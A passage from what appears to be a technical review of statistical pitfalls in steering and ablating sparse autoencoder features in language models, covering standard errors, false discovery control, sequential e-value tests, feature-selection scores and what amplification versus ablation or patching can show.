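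$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{FQ}.$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for features, 22 for questions and 39 for the remainder. With 20 features and 200 questions, the standard error of the average is 1.8 points. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would understate it as 0.7. Steering 200 features instead of 20 lowers the standard error only to 1.6, because the questions stay the same. Keeping 20 features and using 2,000 questions lowers it to 0.9.

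Reusing the questions also makes different features' results correlated. In this example, the errors in any two features' scores have a correlation of 0.24. If the test contains many questions that steering in any direction would make the model get wrong, all 20 features will look harmful, so a finding that 18 of 20 lowered accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The features also share any error in the unsteered score. If the model samples its answers and scores 2 points too high by chance in the unsteered run, every feature's effect on accuracy will look 2 points worse than it is. Repeating the unsteered run several times reduces this error.

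The term $\sigma_a^2$ is needed only if the claim is about all the features that the same rule might select, rather than just these 20.

### Paired differences and the spread between features

An experimenter can compare the steered and unsteered answers to each question instead of just the overall scores. Suppose accuracy on 200 questions rises from 60 to 65 per cent. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points, and the gain could easily be chance. But suppose both scores came from the same questions, and steering corrected 14 wrong answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. The standard error would then be 2.1 points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

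The same gain of 5 points could also come from 50 corrected answers and 40 spoiled ones. Pairing would hardly reduce the standard error in that case, but it would show that steering had changed nearly half the answers for a small net benefit. *CorrSteer* (2025), which presents a method for choosing steering features, compares its steering with ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU. The two methods brought a small Gemma model to almost the same accuracy, 55.5 per cent with steering and 55.8 with fine-tuning. Steering changed 879 answers, of which 21 per cent (fewer than 200) became wrong, while fine-tuning changed 2,724, of which 41 per cent (about 1,100) became wrong.

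Plotting every feature's effect shows whether a mean comes from a few strong features or many weak ones, but some of the spread in the plot is noise. With the standard deviations used above, the measured effects of 20 features with identical true effects would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Subtracting the variance due to noise from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real variance. If the observed standard deviation is 4.1 points, the estimated real one is $\sqrt{4.1^2 - 2.8^2} \approx 3$ points.

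### The best of many

Noise matters more when the experimenter reports only the best feature. In the same example, the best of 20 features with no effect would typically appear to raise accuracy by about 5 points, and the best of 1,000 by about 9. Trying several coefficients for each feature raises the expected maximum further. If the experimenter uses the test questions to choose the feature, coefficient or layer, the accuracy reported on those questions is biased upward for the same reason.

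The simplest remedy, as with amplification levels, is to choose features on one part of the data and measure them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences three ways, with 60 per cent for training the SAE, 20 per cent for choosing features and 20 per cent for testing them. A feature that was chosen by luck has no advantage in the test data. Splitting leaves less data in each part, so both the choice and the measurement become less precise.

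A held-out test corrects the estimate for a badly chosen feature but does not improve the choice. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes two scores that pick poor candidates. Ranking features by how often they are active favours those that are nearly always on, and every "most interpretable" feature it returned had "the" as its top token. Another score divides the frequency of a token when the feature is active by its frequency in the whole text. If the text has $N$ tokens and the feature is active on $n$ of them, including all $m$ occurrences of a rare token, the score is

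$$\frac{m/n}{m/N} = \frac{N}{n}.$$

The number of occurrences cancels out. A feature that was active once, on a token that appeared once, gets the highest possible score.

### Controlling false discoveries

An experimenter compiling a list of features that work also needs to know the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries in the list. Suppose 50 of 1,000 features have real effects, and a test at the 5 per cent level detects 80 per cent of those. The list will contain 40 real discoveries and about 48 false ones.

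The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit the false discovery rate. The experimenter chooses a target rate $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$ features. With 20 features and a target of 10 per cent, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1, the procedure accepts two features, whereas an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level would accept four. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies this correction to ablations of features that are active on only one word or word piece.

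Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method, called knockoffs. For each feature, a program generates a synthetic copy whose activations have the same correlations with the other features but carry no further information about the label the researcher wants to predict. A regression then predicts the label from the real features and the copies together. Each feature's score is the size of its own coefficient minus that of its copy:

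$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

A feature with no association of its own is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many scores above $t$ are false. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar tested features from the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768 features. At a target rate of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of the 512, so at most 11 scores were below $-t$.

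Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent represent noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support this. It limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so a feature may have gone unselected because there was too little data. The copies are also drawn from a Gaussian distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative, so the 10 per cent limit on false discoveries is approximate. Choosing the most active features may have excluded good candidates, since two of the ten highest-scoring features were active on only 5 to 7 per cent of inputs.

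The method's main limitation for steering, which Enkhbayar acknowledges, is that it tests only for an association with the label. Knockoffs can produce a better shortlist of features, but the experimenter still has to intervene on them to test whether they affect the model's behavior.

### Tests that allow early stopping

Experimenters often look at the results as they come in and stop once the effect seems clear, which ordinary significance tests don't account for. If a feature has no effect and they test it after every batch of questions, stopping when the p-value falls below 0.05, their false positive rate will be well above 5 per cent.

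Sequential tests use e-values to solve the problem. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. In that case, the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Multiplying independent e-values gives another e-value, so evidence can accumulate question by question.

For example, the experimenter could start at 1, multiply by 1.5 whenever steering corrects an answer and multiply by 0.5 whenever it spoils one. If both are equally likely, the expected multiplier is 1. After the 14 corrections and 4 spoiled answers in the earlier example, the product is about 18, just short of 20. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.03 for the same results, so a test that lets the experimenter stop at any time requires stronger evidence. But the experimenter can add more questions and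 keep multiplying, because if steering has no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, builds such a sequence for each feature from paired ablations, then limits the false discovery rate with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. This procedure remains valid however the features' results depend on one another, so it suits experiments that reuse the same questions. Accepting 6 of 89 features at a 5 per cent rate requires a high e-value for each of the six, at least $89/(6 \times 0.05)$, or about 297.

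Khera found six features among 89 candidates in GPT-2 small. The task was to finish sentences with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary. Five of the six features already had published interpretations that fitted the task. Knockoffs found none on the same data, but this comparison may be unfair. At a 5 per cent rate, Enkhbayar's threshold rule selects either no features or at least 20, because of the 1 in its numerator. If Khera used that rule, knockoffs could not have selected just six.

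Asiaee's method produces confidence intervals that stay valid when the experimenter checks the results repeatedly. It can also use paired differences, and it divides the permitted error among the candidates when the experimenter plans to report the best one. The type of interval can greatly affect how many tests are needed. Asiaee tested whether restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90 per cent of its performance on the same naming task. Confirming this took 1,875 tests with an interval based only on the number of tests and the range of the scores, but 102 with one that also adapts to the variance. Asiaee notes that neither interval can show that the experimenter is measuring the right thing.

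### Input features and output features

Statistical corrections help with any set of candidates, but a better selection rule can raise the average. One option is the gradient attribution described under "Why activation data cannot show what a feature does". Arad and colleagues proposed another, which distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that change the output.

Their input score compares the tokens that most activate a feature with a list of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. They collected 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and took the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of these tokens that are also in the list of 20. The output score, described earlier, measures how much strong amplification raises the probability of a listed token after a neutral prompt.

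Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the early layers and close to zero in the last third, while output scores followed the opposite pattern. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

A feature can have a low input score and still respond to something recognisable. For example, a feature that activates on "Golden" and promotes "Gate" would have an input score of zero, although both its trigger and its effect are clear. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates input from output more cleanly. It compares the encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to find which tokens activate a feature, and the decoder direction with the output weights to find which tokens it promotes. A feature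 can then be interpretable on one side but not the other.

To test whether output scores predict steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short steered text. The average over all features was 0.5 to 0.6. Removing features with output scores below 0.01, about 60 per cent of the total, raised the average by around 0.4. This implies that the remaining features averaged nearly 1 and the removed ones about 0.3, a difference not visible in the overall average. With a threshold of 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes showed no significant gain.

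Part of the improvement comes from the choice of layer, since using only later layers raised the average to about 0.8 without any filtering. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the outcome both depend on the same 20 tokens, and a feature that promotes "hair" after one prompt will probably do so after others.

The AxBench test is more independent because a judge model rates the text against the feature's label. The benefit of filtering was less regular on this test. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, thresholds of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave scores of 0.325, 0.373 and 0.338, compared with 0.293 without a filter. Most of the gain reported earlier appeared only at the strictest threshold, 0.1. These results support using the output score to remove features that do nothing, but not to rank features precisely.

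### Interpretable SAEs and steering scores

If more interpretable features steered better, researchers could choose features by their interpretability scores. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) tested whether they do by comparing whole SAEs. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model's labels predicted its features' activations, and its steering on AxBench's scale.

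They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of SAEs in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.30, so the rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs. It was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. For SAEs with 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

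Each data point in this study is an average over 100 features. The results show that SAEs with more interpretable features tend to steer somewhat better, but they don't show whether the same is true of features within one SAE, where the more interpretable ones could even steer worse.

The researchers then selected features by how much amplification changed the model's confidence in its next token. They measured confidence with the average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens and kept the features that changed it most, in either direction. Selection raised the steering scores:

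| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The study reports an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over the output score. The averages in the table imply improvements of only 41, 37 and 13 per cent, so the higher figure is probably the mean of the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which can be very large when the starting score is low. The researchers also divided the ranked features into tiers, tested subsets and kept the best one for each SAE. Unless they then scored that subset on new instructions, some of the gain comes from picking the highest of several noisy averages.

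Their most striking conclusion is that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features. The evidence is a coefficient of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage gain in its steering score from selection. This shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but more interpretable SAEs could still steer better afterwards. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second still steers better, although its gain is 100 per cent and the first one's is 200 per cent.

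### How many correlated features survive an intervention

*CorrSteer* finds candidate features with a search that takes little compute, then tests their causal effect by steering. The model first answers questions from a task, and the method records each feature's highest activation over the tokens the model generates. It then selects the feature in each layer whose activation correlates best with success. Each feature's steering coefficient is its average activation on successful answers, which keeps steering close to the feature's natural range. Finally, the method steers on validation data and drops features that don't help.

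The share of features that survived this step varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, the search supplied one feature for each of 31 layers:

| Task | Features kept, of 31 |
|---|---|
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 27 |
| MMLU | 24 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 17 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 5 |

Over the five tasks, 87 of 155 features were kept. With Gemma-2-2B, only 7 of 25 were kept for each type of BBQ question. Dropping the other 18 raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 62.1 to 66.0 per cent, compared with 59.5 without steering. The full set had looked moderately useful because its average combined the effects of helpful and harmful features.

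These survival rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a useless feature would pass. If any improvement on the validation data counts, up to half of useless features would pass by chance, which is close to the rates for Llama on BBQ. The gain in accuracy from pruning is better evidence that the check works than the number of features that survive.

*CorrSteer* also tested random features and features selected with shuffled success labels. Both reduced accuracy on MMLU to about 6 per cent, far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. The features selected with the real labels did no such damage, which shows that the choice of features matters. But a control that breaks the output is easy to beat, so it can't show how much better those features are than harmless ones.

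Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that steer with hundreds of features at once, ranked by activation statistics. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets did better than the original top 100. Liu et al. take this as direct evidence that better combinations exist, but some of the 32 sets would also do better by chance, so the result needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

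They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept among several features. Some of these are less active and get low ranks, although their directions are similar and may steer just as well. Adding such neighbours to the selected set improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, method and task, by 0.02 to 4.5 points. In a related result, Khan and colleagues found that single features with many close neighbours among the decoder directions tended to need smaller coefficients, possibly because pushing along one direction also moves the activations along the others.

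### Uniform and selective amplification in image models

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares amplifying all of an input's active features with amplifying a relevant subset. The experiments use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space and can classify an image by finding the closest class name. The uniform method multiplies every active SAE feature by the same factor, adds the resulting change to the image's vector, and scales the vector back to its original length.

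It improved accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points on three main datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, one version of CLIP gained 3.5 points on average, but 25 points on tractors and 23 on forests. The five classes that gained most account for nearly 30 per cent of the total improvement.

These gains are weak evidence about individual features. Before rescaling, the uniform method turns the vector $\mathbf{x}$ into

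$$\mathbf{x} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) - \alpha\mathbf{e},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength, $\mathbf{b}$ is approximately the average image vector and $\mathbf{e}$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE were perfect, $\mathbf{e}$ would be zero and the method would simply push each image further from the average. Anyone could do that without an SAE, and how the SAE divided the vector into features would make no difference.

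The selective method does depend on the features. For each image, it finds the 50 most similar training images and separates those with the most common label from the rest. It then amplifies features that are more active in the first group and suppresses those more active in the second. Chatzoudis and colleagues ran it both with the true labels of the similar images, to estimate the best possible result, and with labels guessed by CLIP. As a control, they calculated the same difference between groups from CLIP's vectors, without an SAE. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one version of CLIP.

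| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 (birds) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.07 | 51.76 | 56.64 |
| Uniform amplification | 64.52 | 52.69 | 58.14 |
| Selective, true labels | 81.95 | 58.84 | 73.27 |
| No SAE, true labels | 81.85 | 56.42 | 80.38 |
| Selective, guessed labels | 77.11 | 52.81 | 72.12 |
| No SAE, guessed labels | 77.22 | 47.89 | 74.06 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that SAEs contain useful features that are difficult to select. The large gap between uniform and selective amplification fits this view, but the control without an SAE achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-100 and a larger gain on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the improvement therefore came from the neighbouring images and their labels. SAE features had the clearest advantage on the bird images with guessed labels, where selective amplification raised accuracy by 1.1 points and the control reduced it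 by 3.9.

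## What steering and ablation each show

Suppose amplifying a feature labelled "refusal" makes a model refuse harmless requests. A researcher might draw any of five conclusions, and amplification supports some much better than others.

| Conclusion | Support from amplification | What else would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction can produce refusals | Direct, for the strengths and prompts tested | More strengths and prompts |
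| The label is right | Good, if rival labels predict something else | Features with similar labels |
| The model uses the feature in ordinary refusals | Weak | Giving the feature values from natural inputs |
| Refusals need the feature | None | Ablation |
| The feature is the variable the model computes with | Weak | All of these tests, on varied prompts and combined with other interventions |

A model can use a feature without needing it. For example, it may use one feature in every ordinary refusal and still refuse without it, because another feature carries the same information.

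Ablation complements amplification because it removes a feature's contribution to the model's computation on a real prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as a test of necessity and amplification as a test of sufficiency. If ablating a feature stops a behaviour, the feature was necessary for that behaviour on the prompts tested. Amplification that causes the behaviour shows that the feature's direction is sufficient in that context, but the intervention may have bypassed the computation that normally activates the feature.

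### Two features that carry the same information

Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two features, A and B. Both are 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model refuses if $y = 1$ and answers if $y = 0$. Its later layers might compute $y$ in any of these ways:

- Either feature is enough: $y = \min(1,\ a + b)$.
- The model needs both: $y = \min(1,\ \max(0,\ a + b - 1))$.
- A is dormant: $y = \min(1,\ b + \max(0,\ a - 2))$.

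A dormant feature affects the output only above 2, twice its natural maximum, so it plays no part in ordinary refusals.

| Later layers | Harmful request, A ablated | Harmless request, A set to 1 | Harmless request, A set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Needs both | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| A is dormant | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |

When either feature A or feature B is enough to cause a refusal, ablating only one of them changes nothing, but amplifying either one produces a refusal. An experimenter who relied only on single ablations would conclude that neither feature matters, although ablating both would stop the refusals.

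Amplifying feature A to three times its maximum produces a refusal in all three models, so strong amplification can't distinguish a feature the model relies on from one it never uses. Ablation can't distinguish a redundant feature from a dormant one, because it gives a null result for both. Setting A to its natural value of 1 does distinguish redundant from dormant features.

The post *how to think about activation patching* describes the same pattern in attention heads. If many heads carry the same information, copying in the activation of any one of them can change the answer, even if no single head is necessary.

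Ablating groups of features can reveal redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. With 300 features active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Researchers therefore need a reason to suspect a particular group. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tests one such group by suppressing three features together.

### Why ablation can understate a feature's role

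An SAE can itself create redundancy by splitting one concept among several features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares ablations in SAEs trained on the same layer of an image encoder from different random starting points. Since one feature in the first SAE may correspond to several in the second, the method can replace it with a combination of up to eight features. Ablating only one of these features might have little effect even if the concept is essential.

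The model may also hold the same information at other tokens and layers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a refusal direction on 100 prompts. Setting the activations' component along that direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points.

Later components may also compensate for an ablation. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small, where "backup" attention heads contributed more after an ablation removed the heads that normally supplied a name. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect between whole layers during factual recall. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation on general text in several models, but it was imperfect and varied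 between heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already counteract the ablated component before anyone intervenes, rather than switching on to replace it afterwards. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 0.3 for every unit the first one adds. Together they add 7, and ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 7. An experimenter who expected a fall of 10 would think the model had repaired part of the damage, when the later neuron had only stopped subtracting 3.

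Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these core neurons' activations and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the core signal, and for 52 of those 68, it rose as the core signal weakened.

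A straight line doesn't by itself rule out a backup. In the example where either feature is enough, B's contribution also rises in a straight line, from 0 to 1, as $a$ falls from 1 to 0. Contributions that were negative before any intervention are better evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' account. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the unedited model, which a backup would not do. The study covers a single task, and the researchers chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so other cases of compensation may work differently.

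The same study questions a common reason for preferring ablation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses ablation because it has no strength to tune. Ahmad and colleagues point out that it still has a strength, which the data sets instead of the experimenter. For each prompt, they take a counterpart with the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's activation minus the prompt's own, setting the neuron to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

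$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Ablating the neuron by setting its activation to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the activation past its value on the false version. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false.

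This is less of a problem for an SAE feature that is inactive on the counterpart. If the feature's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the counterpart, ablating it on the first prompt gives a dose of exactly −1.

### Steering in both directions

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant voice, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. They steered features up and down instead of ablating them, citing redundancy. If they ablated one feature, related features might still carry the information, or the model might recover it from another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

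They therefore steered each feature at 2 and −2 times its maximum activation, generating 72 texts from 12 prompts. Steering in both directions can reveal effects that amplification alone would miss. Of 92 features that made text more literary when amplified, 11 brought out the assistant's voice or manner when steered negatively.

Steering can't substitute for ablation, even though redundancy is a good reason to distrust a null ablation. If ablating a feature has no effect but amplifying it does, the feature could be redundant, but it could also be dormant. Negative steering also differs from removing the feature. If a feature's maximum activation is 4 and its current activation is 1.2, ablation moves the residual stream by 1.2, while steering at −2 times the maximum moves it by 8. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering is off-distribution, and they base their conclusions on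 the direction and consistency of the effects rather than their size.

They also steered with 150 random directions. Of these, 86 had an effect consistent enough to pass their filter, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a feature is special. Some of the selected features brought out the assistant, but none of these 86 directions did. Only a few of the selected features had this effect, but if random directions had produced it as often, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3 per cent.

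Steering in both directions also helps to rule out general damage, which should make answers worse in either direction. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this in *ScopeSAE* to test a new SAE design. For each token, their SAE is trained on the activation from the layer that matters most to the model's prediction, as estimated from gradients. They picked features that were more active on helpful or on harmful responses in a public dataset, then amplified and suppressed them in a small Llama model. GPT-4o compared each steered answer with the original. The table shows the percentage of steered answers it preferred.

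| Intervention | Expected if the labels are right | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful features amplified | Above 50 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| Helpful features suppressed | Below 50 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmful features amplified | Below 50 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Harmful features suppressed | Above 50 | 62.9 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 |

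Only ScopeSAE's features followed the expected pattern in all four conditions. The TopK results for helpful features look more like damage, since the answers got worse whether the features were amplified or suppressed. Suppression alone, with a win rate of 34 per cent, would have seemed to confirm the features' label.

The baselines' percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 comparisons per condition. If ScopeSAE's rates come from similar numbers of comparisons, each has a standard error of about 7 points, so 62.5 per cent alone is not clearly above chance. The gap of 27.5 points between amplifying and suppressing helpful features is stronger evidence, at nearly three standard errors. This gap supports the claim that the directions affect answer quality as expected from their labels, but it doesn't show that the model uses these features when it writes a helpful answer without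 steering.

### Using values from natural inputs

To test how a model uses a feature naturally, an experimenter can copy the feature's activation from one real prompt into another, a form of activation patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. An experimenter can test whether activations are sufficient for a behaviour by copying them from a prompt that shows it into one that doesn't, and whether they are necessary by copying in the other direction.

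Che and Li tested a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on the names of unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs. Earlier work had found that steering this feature made the model say it didn't know the answer, and Che and Li reproduced the effect. Strong steering raised the share of such replies from 33 to 79 per cent. When they instead set the feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name, near the 95th percentile of its activations, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2).

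The gap between 46 and 1.5 points overstates the effect of leaving the natural range, because the strong steering also acted on every later token of the prompt. In a fairer comparison, Che and Li set the feature at the same single token to the value the published steering reaches, which raised the share by 12 points. Most of the effect at that token therefore appeared only beyond the natural range, as it would with a dormant feature.

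When Che and Li set the refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points. The method was therefore sensitive enough to detect an effect, and a lack of sensitivity does not explain the small effect at the natural value.

Another of their tests used pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions contained the common name. Copying the whole activation vector from the common name into the prompt with the rare one recovered almost all of this gain. Copying only the value of a feature for familiar names recovered none of it. The useful information was present at the layer and token where the vector was copied, but not in that feature alone.

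Che and Li express the results of patching as a share of the natural difference between two kinds of prompt. For installation, which copies in the value associated with the behaviour, the share is

$$\frac{\text{rate with the value installed} - \text{rate without it}}{\text{natural difference in rates}}.$$

Removal copies the feature's opposite value into a prompt that shows the behaviour. A third test, rescue, edits an earlier layer to suppress the behaviour, restores the feature's natural value at a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Rescue can detect a feature that ablation misses. For example, if either feature A or feature B is enough to cause a refusal, ablating A alone has no effect because B still causes it. But if an earlier edit turns both off, restoring A alone brings the refusal back.

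| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| SAE feature for known names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

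As a set, the agreement features behave close to how we would expect the model's own variable to behave. Removing the Gemma direction matters more than installing it, which resembles the case where the model needs both features. The Llama direction looks redundant on the first two tests, but its rescue score is lower than simple redundancy would predict. Che and Li suggest that later compensation may have weakened the removal and rescue effects. The confidence intervals for the two SAE features all included zero, so their small shares are imprecise.

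Che and Li had to move the stream about 3.5 times as far as the requested change to make the SAE's encoder output the requested value for the unknown-name feature, so the altered stream may not have been natural. The agreement results also depended on how they wrote the values into the model. With a change that matched the requested encoder values more exactly, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56.

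### A control handle or an internal variable

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful steering identifies a control handle, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when someone steers along it. Saying that the model represents honesty, for example, is a further claim that the direction corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. The steering vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

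Templeton and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They thought the feature labels matched how the model uses the features, because steering had the effects the labels predicted.

A successful prediction of this kind is compelling evidence for part of that conclusion, namely that the feature corresponds to the right concept. Joshi and colleagues' alternatives don't make it likely that steering along an unrelated direction would make Claude say it is the Golden Gate Bridge. But the prediction could succeed even if the feature's direction only roughly matched that of the model's own variable. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.6, steering at ten times the feature's maximum activation would still move the activations by six times that maximum along the variable's direction.

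The feature for unknown names is a reason for caution about the rest of the conclusion. Steering with it also had the effect expected from its label, yet its natural values had little effect. That expected effect was less specific than the one for the bridge feature, since many disturbances might make a model output "I don't know". A more specific prediction makes the label more credible, but it doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength.

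Templeton and colleagues came closer to testing natural use with the code-error feature. They turned it down on code that activated it, and the model ignored the bug. However, they clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum activation. Clamping it to zero would have shown whether the model needed the feature to notice the bug.

Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether a direction works across different kinds of input, has specific effects and combines properly with other interventions. Researchers could test the addition feature this way, since it made the model answer 3 when asked to multiply 1 by 2. If the feature represents addition, the same steering should make the model answer 9 when asked to multiply 4 by 5, and also changing the model's internal representation of the 4 to a 6 should make it answer 11. A direction that only promoted the answer "3" would produce neither result.

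Their standard for necessity is harder to apply. They define it as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the feature is removed. A researcher can run a neural network on the same prompt with and without the feature, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. But the researcher still has to decide whether later components may respond to the ablation. In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −3, ablation lowers the score by 7 if the later neuron can respond and by 10 if it is held fixed. Both answers are correct, so a claim of necessity has to specify whether later components were held fixed.

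### Interpreting a null result

When steering has no effect, the experimenter should first check that the intervention worked as intended. The code might push in the wrong direction, as in Bal's test that gave an effect of exactly zero, or fail to change the activations at all. Running the encoder on the altered stream shows whether the feature reached its target value. A positive control shows whether the experiment could have detected an effect. Another check is to write the feature's existing value back, which should change nothing.

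If the set-up works, a null result at a natural level means changing this feature alone had no detectable effect on the prompts tested. The feature may still have an effect in combination with others, as in the example where refusal requires both A and B. A small effect may also have gone undetected. For the unknown-name feature, the confidence interval excluded a rise of more than 4.2 points but not a smaller one.

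If amplifying a feature to a high level has no effect, that is stronger evidence that the direction can't produce the behaviour, provided the output is still coherent, since damage to the text could hide the effect. In all three models of refusal above, setting A to 3 had an effect, even when A was dormant. The behaviour may also have been so common already that amplification could hardly increase it. In that case, suppressing the feature or using prompts on which the behaviour is rarer would be a better test.

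Even a sound null result may apply only to the prompts tested. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, compared two features that seemed to represent green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected mostly to later features concerning the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

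## A test case: supposed reasoning features on mathematics and science benchmarks

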